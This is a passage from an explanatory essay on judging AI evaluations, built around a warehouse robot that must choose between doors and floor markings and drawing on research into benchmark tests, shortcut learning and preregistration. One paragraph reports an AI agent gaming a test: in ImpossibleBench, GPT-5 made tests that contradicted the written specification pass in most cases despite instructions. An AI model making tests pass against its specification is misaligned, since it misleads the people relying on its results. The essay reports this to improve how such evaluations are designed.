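A similar problem occurs in software benchmarks that give an AI agent a description of a bug and grade its fix with tests the agent never sees. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) shows that in some benchmarks these tests often require details the description doesn't mention. One description asked only that a date widget stop crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test required the exact output "0-0-0", so a fix that prevented the crash but returned the submitted values would fail.

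Aggarwal and Hu had two language models sort each test's requirements into those the task description states, those that convention or existing code settles, and those left open. For each open requirement, the models had to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it, or explain why there wasn't one. The researchers flagged a task when both models judged a test too strict. The method caught 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. It also flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that people had already screened for this problem.

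A tester can sort cues the same way. The robot's instructions may mention doors, and the site rules may settle whether vehicles must stay on the paint. If neither settles what to do at an unmarked door, the tester should try to describe a sensible robot that would stop there and another that would drive on. If only one sounds sensible, the intended behavior probably isn't in doubt.

The conflict cases, markings without doors and doors without markings, are informative only if the robot can detect both cues. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known set of test pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In many of them, such as a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, even people could barely recognise one of the cues. The usual score, a ratio of shape answers to texture answers, can hide this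 problem. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%.

The tester could train a copy of the robot, with the same camera, to stop only at doors. If the copy can't learn this, the original may have driven past unmarked doors because they are hard to see.

### Recording the verdicts

The engineers, the safety manager and the warehouse staff each favoured a different reading, so their verdicts on the two kinds of conflict case differ:

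| What the robot meets | Engineers | Safety manager | Warehouse staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, no door | drive on | stop | drive on |
| Door, no marking | stop | drive on | drive on |

The tester should keep the three groups' verdicts separate and score the robot against each. Taking the majority verdict in each row would make "drive on" correct in both rows, which amounts to requiring both a door and a marking, even though two of the three groups prefer "markings" to that reading.

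According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), persistent disagreement among expert raters often means that a standard is ambiguous and needs revision, but sometimes reasonable experts disagree at a deep level. A clearer definition may end the dispute if the engineers and the safety manager only understand "bay" differently, but it won't if they disagree about what the markings are for.

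Forcing each person to choose one answer also loses information. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how to choose a language model to grade other models' outputs. Developers usually compare the candidates with human raters who must pick a single answer, even if they think several are reasonable. In an experiment on toxic comments, the grader chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose when they allowed for raters finding more than one answer reasonable. An engineer who thinks stopping and driving on are both acceptable at an unmarked door should be able to record that separately from "undecided", which means the company still needs to decide.

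A test may often leave a cue's status undecided. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes an automated checker that compares software tests with the recorded intentions behind them. Of 22 real conflicts from software projects, it confirmed nine, found no conflict in one, and returned "inconclusive" for the other twelve.

The tester should also decide beforehand how to score these cases. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician reviewed reference verdicts and called some cases ambiguous. Agreement was 81.3% if each ambiguous case counted as half an agreement, and 96.9% if it counted as a full one. The simplest policy for the warehouse is to leave undecided cases out of the scores and report how many there were.

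### When the right answer is to ask

Ordinary benchmarks give an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly the same credit as one that finds out what it is. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured information in 300 coding and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. They scored the questions by

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

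where precision is the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and recall is the share of the gaps it resolved. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% when it had all the information but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask.

The same score would suit a robot that can call an operator. It would penalise the robot both for silently picking an action at an unmarked door and for calling about every bay.

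A test's result may depend on whether the system can ask a human for guidance. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, and told them to follow the specification, so the correct choice was clear. In one set of tasks, GPT-5 still made the contradictory tests pass 54% of the time. When it could stop and flag the problem for a human, the rate fell to 9%, though the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A robot that can only stop or drive on cannot get a "should ask" case right, so the tester should report those cases separately.

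### The robot's three scores

Suppose the tester runs 100 cases of each kind, with these results:

| What the robot meets | Stops | Drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Marking, no door | 96 | 4 |
| Door, no marking | 5 | 95 |

The score depends on the reading:

| Reading | Correct at stray markings | Correct at unmarked doors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at doors | 4 | 5 | 9 of 200 |
| Stop at markings | 96 | 95 | 191 of 200 |
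| Stop only where both are present | 4 | 95 | 99 of 200 |

If doors are the goal, the 9 is enough to conclude that the robot learned a shortcut, because the robot nearly always makes the wrong choice at spots that have a door or a marking but not both. That doesn't mean it will be wrong 95% of the time at work, where most spots have both or neither. At the freshly painted sites described earlier, 1% of spots are unmarked doors and 2% are stray markings, so these mistakes would affect about 2.9% of spots. At the sites with worn paint, where a quarter of all spots are unmarked doors, they would affect about 26%.

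If markings are the goal, the company can say, based on the 191, that the robot handles these conflicts well. It still can't conclude that the robot would ignore a marking painted by a vandal, because the test included no such cases.

The robot is right at 95 of the unmarked doors but only 4 of the stray markings. A robot that guessed would also total about 99, but it would get about half of each kind right. If the company requires both cues, it can conclude that the robot needs a marking before it will stop, as it should, but almost ignores whether there is a door. The tester should report the raw counts for each kind as well as the total, because the total hides this difference.

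The first two readings require opposite actions in every conflict case, so their scores would add up to 200 for any robot, and no robot can do well under both. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this for a simple model with two cues. A classifier's accuracy on conflict cases if one cue is the goal and its accuracy if the other is the goal always add up to 100%.

With 100 cases of each kind, the robot's true stopping rate is probably between 90% and 98% at stray markings and between 2% and 11% at unmarked doors. This assumes that the cases vary as much as real ones do. 100 pictures of the same door would be much weaker evidence. The counts also describe only one trained robot. If the company trains five and one of them follows doors, it should report the counts for each robot separately, because an average would not accurately describe any of them.

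Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, warn against using a network's preference between conflicting cues to measure how much it relies on each cue in normal use. The network may follow one cue only because that cue stands out more. They instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when they suppressed local shape. Earlier tests with conflicting cues had suggested that such networks rely mainly on texture.

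The robot's conflict cases are already somewhat like this, because each one lacks a cue, but the paint in them is either fully there or gone. A tester could also fade the paint gradually in front of real doors to see whether the robot starts to use the door when the marking becomes hard to see.

### A new warehouse may not be a new test

Conflict cases take work to build, so the company might prefer to try the robot in a third warehouse. If the same crew painted that warehouse, every door will have a marking. The robot will do well there, but the company won't learn which cue the robot follows.

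In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset by accuracy on each of five other datasets. They also ranked the models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to those that appear in the question. They measured this reliance by comparing each model's accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut could answer with its accuracy on questions the shortcut couldn't answer.

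If a test on new data reveals shortcuts, the two rankings should agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that they are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Data used to rank the models by accuracy | Correlation with the ranking by shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (unseen questions) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

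Two of the new datasets were much worse at revealing shortcuts than unseen SQuAD questions. Picking the most accurate model on certain datasets could mean picking one that relied on shortcuts 23% more on average.

The datasets share shortcuts, which is part of the explanation. When Štefánik and colleagues trained the same network on each dataset, the versions trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the version trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore do well on new data because it uses a shortcut. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best dataset for revealing shortcuts.

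The study covers one kind of task and only shortcuts that researchers already knew about. The status of one of these shortcuts is slightly unclear. An answer to a "who" question should usually name a person, so looking for a person is legitimate, but taking the first person mentioned is a shortcut.

### When the verdicts feed back into training

A wrong verdict does more harm if the company trains the robot on it. Suppose markings define the bays, but the tester thinks doors do. The tester records 191 errors, and the company retrains the robot to stop at unmarked doors and drive past stray markings. If the tester then repeats the test with the same verdicts, the score might rise from 9 to 191, which would look like a great success even though retraining had turned a good robot into a bad one.

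Alavi analyses a related problem with edited training examples. To remove a shortcut, developers can change a suspected cue in an example but keep the label, for instance by putting a bird in front of a new background. A validator, often another AI model, then accepts the edits that seem to have left the bird unchanged. Sometimes it wrongly accepts an edit that changed the bird too, so the label is wrong.

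In Alavi's simplified model, each example has a core feature, which is supposed to determine the label, and some shortcuts. The core matches the label with probability p. The edits randomise some of the shortcuts, and the model learns to ignore those. The others remain uncorrected, and shortcut j matches the label with probability ρⱼ. Let δ be the share of training examples that are wrongly accepted edits, in which the core has flipped but the label hasn't. The trained model gets every combination of shortcuts right, as long as the core is intact, only if δ is below

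δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

Here R is the combined strength of the uncorrected shortcuts, calculated by adding up ln(ρⱼ/(1 − ρⱼ)) for each of them. The logistic function σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) converts this back into a probability. With only one uncorrected shortcut, σ(R) is simply that shortcut's reliability. If p is 0.99 and the shortcut's reliability is 0.9, then

δ* = (0.99 − 0.9) / (1.98 − 1) = 0.09/0.98,

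or about 9%. At that point, the faulty edits have reduced the core's match with the training labels from 99% to 90%, so it is no more reliable than the shortcut. With a second uncorrected shortcut of the same reliability, the tolerance falls to about 0.2%. With none, it is 50%.

The formula assumes that the two labels are equally common, that the features are independent once the label is known, and that faulty edits occur at random. It also assumes that every example is edited and that the model is linear and trained on unlimited data without regularization (a penalty on large weights).

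The tolerance can disappear if the training data are noiseless, meaning that the core and the uncorrected shortcuts match the label in every genuine example. A single wrongly accepted edit can then make the model ignore the core completely, because the core contradicts the label in that example and only the shortcut still fits all the data. This result applies to the rule that training approaches if continued long enough, and it requires a suitable genuine example to pair with the faulty one. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Regularization restored some tolerance. A single genuine example in which the shortcut is wrong also gives the core some weight again.

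Alavi also tested neural networks on photographs of birds, correcting the background as a shortcut but leaving a watermark uncorrected. When 5% of the edits were faulty, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In another experiment, with pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as faulty edits increased, without the sharp threshold the formula predicts.

The theorem is about faulty edits. Alavi doesn't apply it to misjudged cues, so what follows is an inference. Suppose again that markings define the bays. A tester who thinks the paint is irrelevant adds or removes it at random in the training images and keeps the labels. This changes the core feature in half of the examples, so δ is 50%. The tolerance is never higher than 50%, however many other shortcuts the tester has corrected, so the robot would learn to ignore the markings. If only one in ten of the people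 editing the images made this mistake, δ would be about 5%, within the 9% tolerance in the example above. Occasional errors may therefore do little harm, but a mistaken belief about the goal removes the right cue altogether when it is applied to every image.

### Can any failure be excused afterwards?

If the company can call a cue legitimate after seeing the results, it can excuse almost any failure. A rule can require the robot to stop or drive on in each of the two kinds of conflict case, so there are four possible rules: the three readings, and "stop wherever there is a door or a marking". Any robot that behaves consistently will score close to 200 under one of them. Passing under some reading is therefore no evidence that a robot is good, because nearly every robot will do so.

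Researchers call this problem hypothesising after the results are known. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that people can do it unintentionally, for example because of hindsight bias. An engineer who sees the robot stop at stray markings may sincerely come to believe that the company always cared about markings.

The best protection is to record the readings and verdicts before the test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends this for experiments on AI systems because they are so cheap that researchers can keep trying variations until one gives the result they want. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a language model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher who chose a version afterwards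 could have reported almost any conclusion. Vaccaro allows researchers to register several versions if they report all the results, and a tester can do the same with readings.

Someone could still test the robot in secret and then present the result as a prediction. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their earlier trials. Dishonest people can lie about those too, but a dated record makes lying riskier.

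A record also doesn't guarantee that the original verdicts were right. The date widget's test was wrong to demand "0-0-0", so an agent could reasonably fail it. To check how often an overly strict test explains a failure, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more fixes through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the fixes that the researchers inspected handled the reported problem but missed a closely related one.

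The 29% is a rough estimate of how many fixes would pass if tests were loosened without justification, and the 61% for the flagged tests is much higher. The model that loosened the tests never saw the fixes, so it couldn't tailor a test to make a particular fix pass. Some of the 61% may still be wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer check.

The company can examine an excuse for the robot in a similar way. Someone who hasn't seen the results can read the site rules, or ask whether the right stopping place would move if a manager had the marking repainted. If the company excuses the robot because markings define the bays, it must judge every other robot by the same rule. A rival that stopped at 95 of the unmarked doors and 4 of the stray markings would then fail, because it scores only 9 if markings are the goal, compared with 191 if doors are.

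If the company changes a verdict, it should publish the original score beside the new one and retest the robot on new cases. Alavi's bird experiment is a good example of an open correction. Alavi had recorded predicted tolerances of 10% with one shortcut corrected and 50% with both, which turned out to be far too high. The formula assumed that the two labels were equally common, but only 21% of the birds belonged to the smaller class. Allowing for this gives predictions of 3% and 21%, which fit the results much better. Alavi states that the correction came after the failure, so readers know that it still needs a test on new data.
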